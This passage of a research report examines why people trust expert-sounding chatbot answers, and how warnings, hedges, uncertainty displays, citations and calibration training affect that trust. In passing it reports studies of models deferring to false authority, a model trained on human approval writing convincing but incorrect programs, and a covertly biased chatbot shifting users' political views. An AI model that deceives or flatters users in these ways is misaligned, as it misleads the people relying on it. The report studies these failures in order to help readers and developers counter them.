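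Claims of authority influence models too. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) added a line to exam questions saying who endorsed a particular answer. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of medical questions correctly without this line. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 35.6 points when a "board-certified physician" did. The model also became more confident when the physician endorsed the wrong answer.

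A model that is right only about half the time can sensibly defer to a doctor, and its accuracy rose by 38.1 points when the doctor was right. But deferring is a problem for a judge, because anyone can write "a physician agrees" without consulting one.

Mammen and colleagues also recorded a model's internal activity while it read correct answers written in the style of a professor or a high-school student, without labeling either writer. Subtracting the difference between the two sets of activity made the model less vulnerable to wrong endorsements from named experts. This suggests that models represent sounding like an expert and being called one in overlapping ways.

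A model judge that agrees with people in one test may not agree with them in another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes model judges whose scores for short stories had correlated fairly well with people's. On 60 new pairs of stories, the judges preferred the newer reasoning model's story in 59, while seven human readers gave that model's stories only 55.2% of their votes. The judges' scores were related to surface features such as shorter sentences. This does not show that the judges were wrong, because the readers barely agreed with each other and stories have no right answer. But a developer who trained a model on the judges' scores would be training it toward a preference that these readers hardly shared.

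### When a check replaces approval

Developers can avoid much of this by rewarding something other than approval. In training with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's final answer to a mathematics problem or runs its code against tests. A wrong answer then gets no reward, even if it would convince readers. Companies now widely use this method to train reasoning models. Factuality training extends the idea to ordinary prose by rewarding claims that agree with reliable sources.

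Zhao and colleagues found that models were less likely to abandon an initially correct answer when they reasoned before replying, by 3.4 to 10.4 percentage points on average. But the reasoning models that Mammen and colleagues tested were about as vulnerable to mistaken experts as other models. Both studies measured whether models resist persuasion, so neither shows whether verifiable rewards make models' own wrong answers less convincing to people.

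A check also protects only against the errors it can detect. Wen and colleagues trained their programming model on automatic tests instead of human ratings. They had noticed that people usually tried only two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, while a full evaluation used 34 on average. After training, the model's programs passed the kind of test people tried more often, but were not much more likely to be correct. More thorough tests would have made it harder for incorrect programs to pass, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no tests.

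The reward for admitting ignorance matters as well. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model gains by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead costs $k$ points, a model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining to answer scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Even then, a program that checks only the final answer gives the model no incentive to sound less sure in its explanation, so the developer would have to reward accurate statements of confidence separately.

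## Is expert style still a sign of accuracy?

Trusting an answer because it sounds expert can be reasonable. If expert-sounding answers are right more often than others, the style is evidence of accuracy. The strength of that evidence depends on who or what wrote the answer.

### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He assumes that the layperson can't settle the question directly, because the experts' arguments rest on claims that only a specialist could assess. The layperson has to judge the experts instead, using their arguments, agreement with other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

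Style matters when a novice judges experts' arguments. Someone who can't follow a debate in detail can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which is some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's point that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people will pay a lot for a convincing one, as they do in lawsuits. Companies that train models on human approval have a similar incentive to make their models sound convincing.

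Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice who can't judge an expert's present claims can still judge some past ones, because some claims become easy to check later. Few people today can work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Software instructions can be checked much sooner. P15 looked for the zigzag option and couldn't find it, which is the kind of evidence Goldman recommends, but P15 still trusted ChatGPT.

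A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. It agrees that novices have little hope of settling the disputed question themselves, but argues for giving up the novice/expert problem.

### Why the style used to carry information

People usually learn to write like specialists while learning the subject. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, borrows a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between speaking the language of a field and being able to contribute to it. Some people can only speak the language, but the two abilities tend to go together, so a reader has some reason to believe a person who writes like a physicist.

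Cost can also make style informative. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, apply an argument that the economist Michael Spence made in 1973 about how employers learn which workers are able. A costly act can reveal ability, even if it is useless in itself, as long as it costs able people less. Suppose that sounding expert is worth $B$ to a writer. It costs $c_K$ in effort for someone who knows the subject and $c_N$ for someone who doesn't. If

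$$c_K < B < c_N$$

then only people who know the subject will take the trouble, and readers can rely on the style. A chemist might explain boiling points in technical prose in ten minutes, while someone else might need days and still make mistakes that give them away.

Language models weaken both links. They can learn the style without the knowledge behind it, and they can write a wrong answer as easily as a right one. For people who use a model, $c_K$ and $c_N$ both fall to almost nothing, so all of them can sound expert and the style no longer shows which of them know the subject.

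### The same prose from a person and from a model

Bayes' rule shows how much a reader should learn from the style. It works with odds, so a 50% chance of being right is odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{expert style} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{expert style} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose human authors show expert style in 80% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones. The style is then four times as common in right answers as in wrong ones, so a reader who was 50% confident that an answer was right should become 80% confident on seeing the style. Now suppose a model shows it in 98% of its right answers and 96% of its wrong ones. The style is then only about 1.02 times as common in right answers, and the same reader should become only 50.5% confident.

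If the model has been right on 90% of similar questions, readers should start with 90% confidence in its answer, not 50%, and the expert style then adds almost nothing. The table shows how confident readers should be after taking the style into account.

| Starting confidence | Expert style, human author | Expert style, model | Plain style, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50.5% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 90.2% | 81.8% |

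A reader who treats the model's prose like a person's will use the wrong column and put the chance that the answer is correct at 97.3% instead of 90.2%. This lowers the apparent chance of an error from about 10% to under 3%, which makes checking seem much less worthwhile.

The last column shows that a lapse from expert style is stronger evidence of whether an answer is right than the style itself. However, the model in this example lapses in only 2% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones, so the reader will rarely get that warning.

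Human experts also lose credibility if readers can't tell whether a person or the model wrote an answer. If people wrote half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, and the model wrote the rest, expert style appears in 89% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones. A reader who gives an answer a 50% chance of being right should raise that only to about 60% on seeing expert style, even when the author is a human specialist.

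These figures are invented, and real answers may differ more. But in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people who read the default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though they could judge the content as well as the style.

### Other familiar checks

Magnus argues that chatbots also undermine most of the other ways people judge what they read. One is to test a source on something you already know and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. With a human author this usually works, because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where yours does. Magnus tried it on ChatGPT in 2023 with the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a name used in only a handful of philosophy papers. ChatGPT could explain a related and much-discussed argument well, then get the thesis badly wrong. In one reply it attributed the thesis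 to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although the thesis is not named after Popper or Lewis.

Obvious mistakes can still give a reader reason to reject an answer. Magnus thinks plausible content can't give a reader reason to accept one, because a chatbot doesn't distinguish asserting from guessing. That conclusion is too strong, because a model's internal confidence gives some indication of whether it is right, even if its default wording conveys little of that confidence.

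Magnus also argues that a chatbot can't be an authority, because it models only language and has no concern for truth. But a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people trust it because it has been accurate. Magnus also accepts a shop's website as good enough evidence that a product is out of stock. His better objection is that a chatbot's reliability varies with the topic, the wording of the question and the latest update, so no single figure describes it. A track record can still help, but it has to be recent and cover similar questions.

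Asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, according to Magnus. Goldman's analysis of agreement between experts gives a more exact answer. A second opinion adds evidence only if

$$P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first right}) > P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first wrong})$$

Agreement from a guru's blind followers is no evidence that the guru is right, because they would agree either way. Chatbots trained on much of the same text probably share many errors, but not all. Suppose a second chatbot gives the same answer as the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. A reader who was 90% confident in the first chatbot's answer should then be about 93% confident after seeing the second give the same one.

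### Complex writing in scientific papers

Science offers a large natural test of what happens when polished writing becomes easy to produce. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online, often before peer review. To estimate which authors had used a model, they compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from before 2023 and in GPT-3.5's rewrites of those earlier abstracts. They measured the complexity of the writing with a standard formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. They judged quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

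More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of a model's help, but a lower chance among papers with them. The researchers found the same reversal for longer words, promotional language and present participial clauses, which GPT-4o overuses. They also found it in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference.

This result is stronger than the invented example predicts. In that example, readers learn almost nothing from the model's style, but here more of that style is a bad sign. This may be because authors with weaker papers let the model write more of the text, so that complexity partly measures how much the model wrote.

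Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect, that their detection method makes mistakes, and that authors who use models may differ from those who don't. Publication and review scores also depend on people's judgments, so reviewers who dislike machine prose could produce the same pattern even if the research were equally good.

The researchers conclude that complex machine-written language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". But reviewers gave papers written this way lower scores, so the language can't have hidden their weaknesses very well from specialists. It may hide them better from readers who can't assess the science. The data end in June 2024, before reasoning models were available, and the researchers say newer models could strengthen, weaken or reverse the pattern.

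### Tailored job applications

Galdin and Silbert could compare workers' writing with whether they went on to do the job well, which is closer to a correct answer. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short pieces of work. A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely the worker had tailored it to the job. The later figures below come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

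| | Before ChatGPT | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that would help a worker as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star completion for each extra point | +1.7 percentage points | 0.0 |

Before ChatGPT, workers spent about a minute and a half on average reading a job advertisement and writing a proposal. Those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to do the job well. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower for tailoring. The time a worker spent still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see how long each worker had spent.

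Proposals did not all become alike. Their scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer told employers who would do good work. Employers continued to favour tailored proposals to some extent, which suggests that they had not fully adjusted. (The completion figures cover only people who got the job, so they may understate what the proposals revealed.)

These results are better evidence for the signalling argument than for any claim about expert style, because tailoring a proposal is different from writing it in an expert style. Before ChatGPT, employers did not reliably value reusable features such as clear English, a professional tone and a list of relevant skills. One likely reason is that a worker could write one polished proposal and paste it into every application. For these employers, polish may already have been a weak signal before language models.

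Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are estimates from the simulation, not measurements of hiring on the website.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when the same website introduced its writing tool in April 2023. They measured tailoring more simply, by the words a proposal shared with the advertisement. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%, and by more among experienced employers. It also fell for proposals that workers wrote without the tool, as one would expect if employers couldn't tell which proposals were written with it.

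Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores instead, which is close to Goldman's advice to use track records. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion, though they call this result preliminary. A market may therefore work well without one of its signals, at least in the short run. But newcomers have no track record, and Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability.

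### Telling a model to be an expert

Many users start a prompt with an instruction such as "You are a world-class physics expert". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often recommend giving the model a role, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. The instruction adds no knowledge to the model, so it is a useful test of whether answers that sound more expert are also more accurate.

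Expert style is generally not a sign of accuracy in a language model's answers. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that giving models expert roles did not reliably improve their accuracy on difficult academic questions, and that roles as experts in the wrong field sometimes reduced it. Telling the model to be a layperson, a young child or a toddler often reduced accuracy too. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* says that roles shape "style, not substance". That is true of the expert roles, because acting like an expert doesn't give a model new knowledge, but not of the toddler role, which can make a model answer as if it knew less than it does.

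*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports tests on six models. Every version of the expert role lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the shortest version lowered it least. Results were mixed on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that a language model usually marks out of 10. Long descriptions of an expert raised scores in five of the eight categories, including science and engineering (by 0.60), but lowered them in coding (by 0.65), humanities and mathematics.

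The paper's explanation is that expert roles interfere with knowledge from the first stage of training. That doesn't easily account for the gain in science and engineering, which also depend on remembered facts. MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so some of these differences are probably chance. A model judge that gives higher scores to an expert manner could also produce gains without better content. The multiple-choice results avoid this problem because scoring them only requires comparing the chosen option with the right one.

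### The case for deferring

None of this shows that people should distrust chatbots. Polished prose is a bad reason to believe a model, but if the model is usually right, a reader who believes it for that reason will usually be right too, and may be right more often than a sceptic.

Even older models are often right. GPT-4o mini answered most of Steyvers and colleagues' full set of trivia questions correctly, and most of the claims models made in the political conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied were accurate, even though the models were trying to persuade.

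Specialists sometimes prefer a model's work too. They can notice more errors than lay readers, such as the 300 people who compared medical answers from doctors and an AI, so their judgment is better evidence. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tao Tu and colleagues at Google had actors playing patients hold text conversations with a model called AMIE and with 20 primary-care doctors. In blinded ratings, specialist physicians scored AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. Its diagnoses were also more accurate, so the specialists were not just responding to its manner. The doctors were at some disadvantage, though, because they don't usually see patients by text chat.

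Readers can also make mistakes by distrusting a model too much. The students who saw ChatGPT-5's answers to law-school entrance questions without explanations rejected so many correct answers that they would have scored higher by copying every one.

Even a good reason for suspicion may not justify overruling a model. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a reader notices something odd in half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. When the reader does notice something odd, the chance that the answer is right is still

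$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 64\%$$

Someone who would be right 60% of the time unaided should not replace the model's answer with their own, but they would have good reason to look up the answer if much depended on it.

This argument depends on knowing how often the model is right, and an overall average can be misleading. A model that is right 90% of the time overall might be right on 98% of common questions, which make up four-fifths of the total, but only 58% of unusual ones. If it answers both kinds in the same assured prose, a reader with an unusual question can't tell from the style that the answer is much less than 90% likely to be right.

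The source of a model's track record also matters. AI companies publish many of the test results for their own models. Goldman gives an example of how funding can affect published findings. Among studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for. Independent tests are better evidence, but they rarely cover the exact kind of question a reader has. Readers' own experience can fill some of the gap if they later find out whether the answers were right.

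## What helps readers resist a convincing wrong answer

A useful remedy helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones, so that they reject more wrong answers without rejecting many right ones. Making readers distrust everything is the easiest way to get them to accept fewer wrong answers, but it does more harm than good when the chatbot is usually right.

How many right answers they can afford to lose depends on the model. Suppose it is right with probability $p$, and a remedy lowers acceptance of right answers by $\Delta H$ and acceptance of wrong ones by $\Delta F$. Readers then judge more answers correctly only if

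$$(1-p)\,\Delta F > p\,\Delta H$$

If the model is right half the time, making readers more skeptical reduces their total mistakes as long as acceptance falls more for wrong answers than for right ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, acceptance has to fall more than nine times as much for wrong answers. These thresholds assume that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. Where a wrong answer could do serious damage, a smaller ratio may be enough.

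### Knowing the subject

Someone who knows the subject can judge an answer's claims as well as its style. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Kou and colleagues, 2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Participants in its user study preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, because the answers were comprehensive and well written. They overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

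That version of ChatGPT is several generations old, so the 52% is out of date. The 39% suggests that knowing how to program gives only partial protection, but measuring how much would require a comparison group of people who don't program. The figure also leaves out how often participants doubted correct statements, which matters because someone who doubted everything would never overlook an error.

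The mammogram experiment is a better test, because very experienced radiologists did much better than inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong and slightly better when it was right. Experience therefore helped radiologists tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but even the very experienced ones misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Expertise also takes years to acquire, and people often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know.

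### Knowing about AI

Learning how chatbots work would be a quick way to resist their wrong answers, if it helped. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans discuss politics with GPT-3.5, which had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Before and after the conversation, participants gave their opinions on little-known topics, such as covenant marriage, and divided a city's budget between four areas. Those who talked to a biased model often shifted toward its bias, even when it ran against their own party's politics. For example, Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average.

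The paper reports that people who said they knew more about AI than the general population were somewhat less affected, but those who noticed the bias were affected as much as anyone else. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes Fisher as suggesting that people might protect themselves by knowing that a bot makes mistakes.

The evidence for this is thin. Of what appear to be twelve tests, the paper reports one result significant at the 5% level and two more at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce about one result at the 10% level.

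The analysis also doesn't seem to test the claim. The paper describes AI knowledge as a control variable, which would make the statistical model

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L + \beta_2 C + \beta_3 K$$

Here $Y$ is the change in opinion (positive if it became more conservative), $L$ and $C$ mark people who talked to the liberal or conservative model, and $K$ marks people who said they knew more about AI. $\beta_3$ measures whether these people moved further to the left or right overall, whichever model they talked to. To show that they were harder to influence, the researchers would need to test whether the effects of $L$ and $C$ were smaller for them, which requires adding the terms $L \times K$ and $C \times K$. The result about noticing the bias has the same problem. Fisher and colleagues call the findings on AI knowledge "hypothesis-generating rather than conclusive", because they did not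 assign that knowledge at random.

*I know very well, but all the same…*, a 2026 blog post from the Dutch ethics centre 4TU.Ethics, argues that AI literacy won't protect people from chatbots because the problem is often what they want rather than what they know. Its example is Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who watched him build the imitation therapist ELIZA in the 1960s but still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. The post is about harmful attachment to chatbots, so it is not direct evidence about wrong answers. But a similar argument may apply to someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes and still wants to finish a task quickly.

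Habits may matter more than general knowledge. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a language model that inserted plausible misinformation. People who relied on the model less made sure they understood the task and went through the material in detail. Those who relied on it more didn't make sure they understood the task, copied whole paragraphs, and accepted misinformation even when they hesitated over it. Careful people may already be better at these tasks, so the study doesn't show that teaching the habits would work. The habits also take up some of the time that using the model was meant to save.

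### Warnings

Chatbots often display a notice that they can make mistakes. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested such a notice on 419 people in the United States. Each person rated 18 answers from GPT-3.5, of which six were true, six had a small error and six had a large one. For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

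| Answer | Accuracy rating out of 5, no warning | Accuracy rating, warning | Errors detected, no warning | Errors detected, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | | |
| Small error | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Large error | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers but not true ones, so readers were better at telling them apart. The gap in ratings between true answers and answers with small errors grew by about a quarter. But the effects were small, and people who saw the warning still missed about two-thirds of the small errors. They also liked and shared false answers about as often as people who didn't see it.

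The answers with small errors were closer to the expert-sounding wrong answers that this report is about. For example, one question was what colour the sun is when viewed from space. The true answer was white. The answer with a small error was pale violet, and it gave the absence of an atmosphere as the reason, much as the true answer did. The answer with a large error was neon green, and it called the colour a "closely guarded secret of space agencies". People may have found the large errors easier to detect because the claims were stranger, because the answers sounded like conspiracy theories, or both.

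Two-thirds of the answers in this experiment were false, so participants had good reason to take the warning seriously. A permanent notice on a chatbot that is usually right would probably have less effect. In the German experiment on sunscreen, a disclaimer made no reliable difference to trust, but all of the information was correct, so that result is compatible with this one. Liao and Sundar's result is harder to reconcile with this one, because their warning icon did not lower trust even though the assistant's information was false. Warnings require almost no effort from readers, but they don't show which answer to check.

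### Saying "I'm not sure"

A hedge can help readers resist a convincing wrong answer because a model can attach it to some answers and not others. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's", 68% when it began with the neutral "I would answer it's", and 4% when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. Smaller differences, such as the one between "I'm pretty sure" (52%) and "I'm fairly sure" (68%), could therefore be chance.

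This strong effect helps readers only if the hedges track the model's real chance of error. Suppose that readers can't judge the content at all, and accept a share $a$ of unhedged answers and a smaller share $b$ of hedged ones. If the model hedges a share $h_R$ of its right answers and $h_W$ of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{right answers accepted} - \text{wrong answers accepted} = (h_W - h_R)(a - b)$$

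Suppose readers accept 96% of unhedged answers ($a$) and 4% of hedged ones ($b$). If a model hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, readers accept 41% of the wrong answers and 78% of the right ones. If it hedges 40% of both, they accept 59% of both. Hedging equally makes readers more sceptical but doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges that were placed at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. The researchers gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any sources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. Two of the groups saw hedges on half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").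 The acceptance rates below are derived from the paper's estimates of accuracy.

| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
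| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

Hedging an answer barely changed $d'$ in the first-person group and lowered $d'$ in the impersonal group, which is roughly what one would expect from hedges that carry no information. But people in the first-person group answered more questions correctly overall than people who saw no hedges (72.8% against 63.9%), and the table suggests that part of their advantage was on unhedged answers. Seeing a system admit doubt some of the time may make people more careful with all its answers.

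First-person hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 points and of right answers by 3.0 points. If people always reacted this way, adding these hedges at random would help only when the model is right less than about 74% of the time. Impersonal hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15.2 points and of right answers by 11.7 points, which puts their limit at about 57%. A search engine that is right half the time is below both limits, but many current models are well above them on ordinary questions.

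Kim and colleagues emphasise that first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the system and raised accuracy, while impersonal hedges did not. But the two groups did not differ significantly on either measure, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones.

People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges). They said they had searched the internet for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. The extra searching is useful if the hedged answers are more likely to be wrong, but otherwise wastes some of their effort. People who had no access to the system did at least as well as any other group, with 74.2% of their answers correct.

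### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A long answer can be right in most places and wrong in one, and a hedge at the start doesn't help a reader find the error. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three more detailed ways of displaying uncertainty. Its 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions using responses from GPT-4o mini, and half of the responses were wrong. One group saw no display of uncertainty, and another saw a bar with a single figure for the whole response. A third group saw a diagram with a figure for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the words the model was less certain about shaded red.

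More detail about the model's uncertainty did not make people more cautious. People who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often than people who saw no display of uncertainty. The bar and the diagram did not raise agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also searched the web less and opened fewer links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

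One problem with shading is what it measures. For a word made of $n$ tokens, to which the model gave probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the researchers calculated

$$\text{uncertainty} = 1 - (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

If a model is equally likely to write "begin" or "start", either word has an uncertainty of 50%, even though the choice doesn't affect the facts. A model can also assign a high probability to every word in a false sentence. Readers who saw mostly unshaded text may have taken the lack of shading as a sign that the answer was right.

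Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to reflect current methods, so they did not select responses for the accuracy of their uncertainty figures. They also calculated uncertainty differently for each display. Their results are therefore better evidence about today's displays than about what a display of accurate figures could achieve. Other evidence on shading is mixed. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which word-level cues reduced overreliance, but often took up readers' time and did not consistently lead them to rely on the right answers.

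### Showing the evidence

Readers may need evidence they can check more than a measure of doubt. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail, an interface that breaks a model's answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches the two sets. It marks the answer's unsupported claims and lists relevant claims that the answer left out.

In a test, 26 NASA scientists and engineers used the new interface for one task and ordinary source citations for another. Each task was to improve a model-written draft of about 300 words on plans for exploring Mars.

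| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft, 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text, out of 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Only the drops in trust and usability were significant. PaperTrail made people more wary of the model, but they kept about as much of the model's text as before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a cluttered new interface under time pressure left participants with little attention for editing.

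The measure of reliance may also have missed useful changes. It compares the draft with the final text after removing common words such as "the":

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{words inserted, deleted or replaced}}{\text{number of words in the longer text}}$$

Someone who corrected the only false figure in a 150-word draft would score 0.993, which counts as almost complete reliance, while someone who rewrote every sentence but kept the false figure would score much lower. The experiment therefore can't show whether people removed more errors with PaperTrail. With only 26 participants and widely varying scores, it could also have missed a modest change in how much they edited.

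Ordinary citations can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, cite research in which citations raised trust even when they offered weak support. In the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta, links to real pages reduced agreement with wrong answers, but most participants never opened one. A citation helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it points to something relevant to the claim and they look at it, or if a missing citation is a reliable sign that the answer may be wrong.

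### What people do in real conversations

Outside experiments, chatbots often don't give people a source to open. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations, most of them with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity. In 368,644 of these, the user replied to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. The chatbot appealed to an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", in 31.9% of those answers, but wrote out a web address in only 1.3%. The program that counted appeals to authority was right about two-thirds of the time in a small test, and allowing for this leaves about 16 appeals for every web address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved, so users could have seen more than the records contain.

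Users visibly questioned 28.7% of these answers. Biswas and Lin distinguish checking, such as asking for a source or "Are you sure?", from challenging, where the user disputes the answer or offers a correction. Both were unevenly distributed, and in the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when users wanted technical help (14.0%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). This fits the idea that people question answers more when errors are easy to find, since faulty code often fails as soon as someone runs it.

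Hedges made little difference. After an answer that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checked to accepted answers was about 10% higher, and the ratio of challenged to accepted answers was about 4% higher. If users normally checked 10 answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check 11 for every 100 after a hedge. The experiments suggest a much stronger effect. One reason may be that the researchers counted any hedging language, including routine qualifications that readers pass over, while the experiments put a plain statement of doubt at the start of the answer. Real answers also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hedging.

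The records can't show whether 28.7% is too much scrutiny or too little, because the researchers did not assess whether the answers were right. A user who checked an answer on the web and then continued the conversation would count as accepting it. The people in one of the collections had chosen to share their conversations publicly, so those conversations may not be typical. The checks that do appear in the records may not have been very useful. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" gets a reply from the same model that wrote the answer, and a sycophantic model may abandon a right answer as readily as a wrong one.

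### Training models to word their confidence accurately

Most of these remedies require more work from the reader. Developers could take on some of that work by training models to sound unsure when they are more likely to be wrong. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, matching the wording to the model's confidence helped readers.

Models don't reliably express uncertainty by default. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research showing that they favour decisive answers and hedge little. In one study, models asked to state their confidence in an explanation gave an average of 94%, regardless of the explanation's quality. In another, they were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when accurate probabilities matter most.

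A developer who wants a model's wording to reflect its uncertainty first has to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Villavicencio and colleagues list three common methods: using the probabilities the model assigns to its words, asking the model for a figure, and asking the same question repeatedly to see how far the answers agree. Further training can then teach the model to use wording that fits the estimate. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites one such method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which improved how well models' hedges matched their uncertainty.

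Matching the wording to the estimate does not make the estimate accurate. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer every time, so a method that relies on agreement between answers would teach it to sound sure. Developers therefore also need to compare the wording with how often the answers are right, subject by subject.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including how confident their answers should sound. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks its model Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence. These documents state what the companies want, but don't show how often their models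 achieve it.

The Model Spec's ranking discourages hedging everything, because a hedge makes a right answer less valuable. It doesn't say how sure a model should be before it drops the hedge, which depends on how much worse one outcome is than another. Suppose the five outcomes, from best to worst, score 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3 points. For a model with probability $p$ of being right, a confident answer is better than a hedged one if

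$$p - 3(1-p) > 0.8p - (1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{2}{2.2} \approx 91\%$$

By the same reasoning, a hedged answer is better than none if $p$ is above about 56%. The model should therefore answer plainly above 91%, hedge between 56% and 91%, and decline below 56%. With a larger penalty for confident errors, it should hedge more often.

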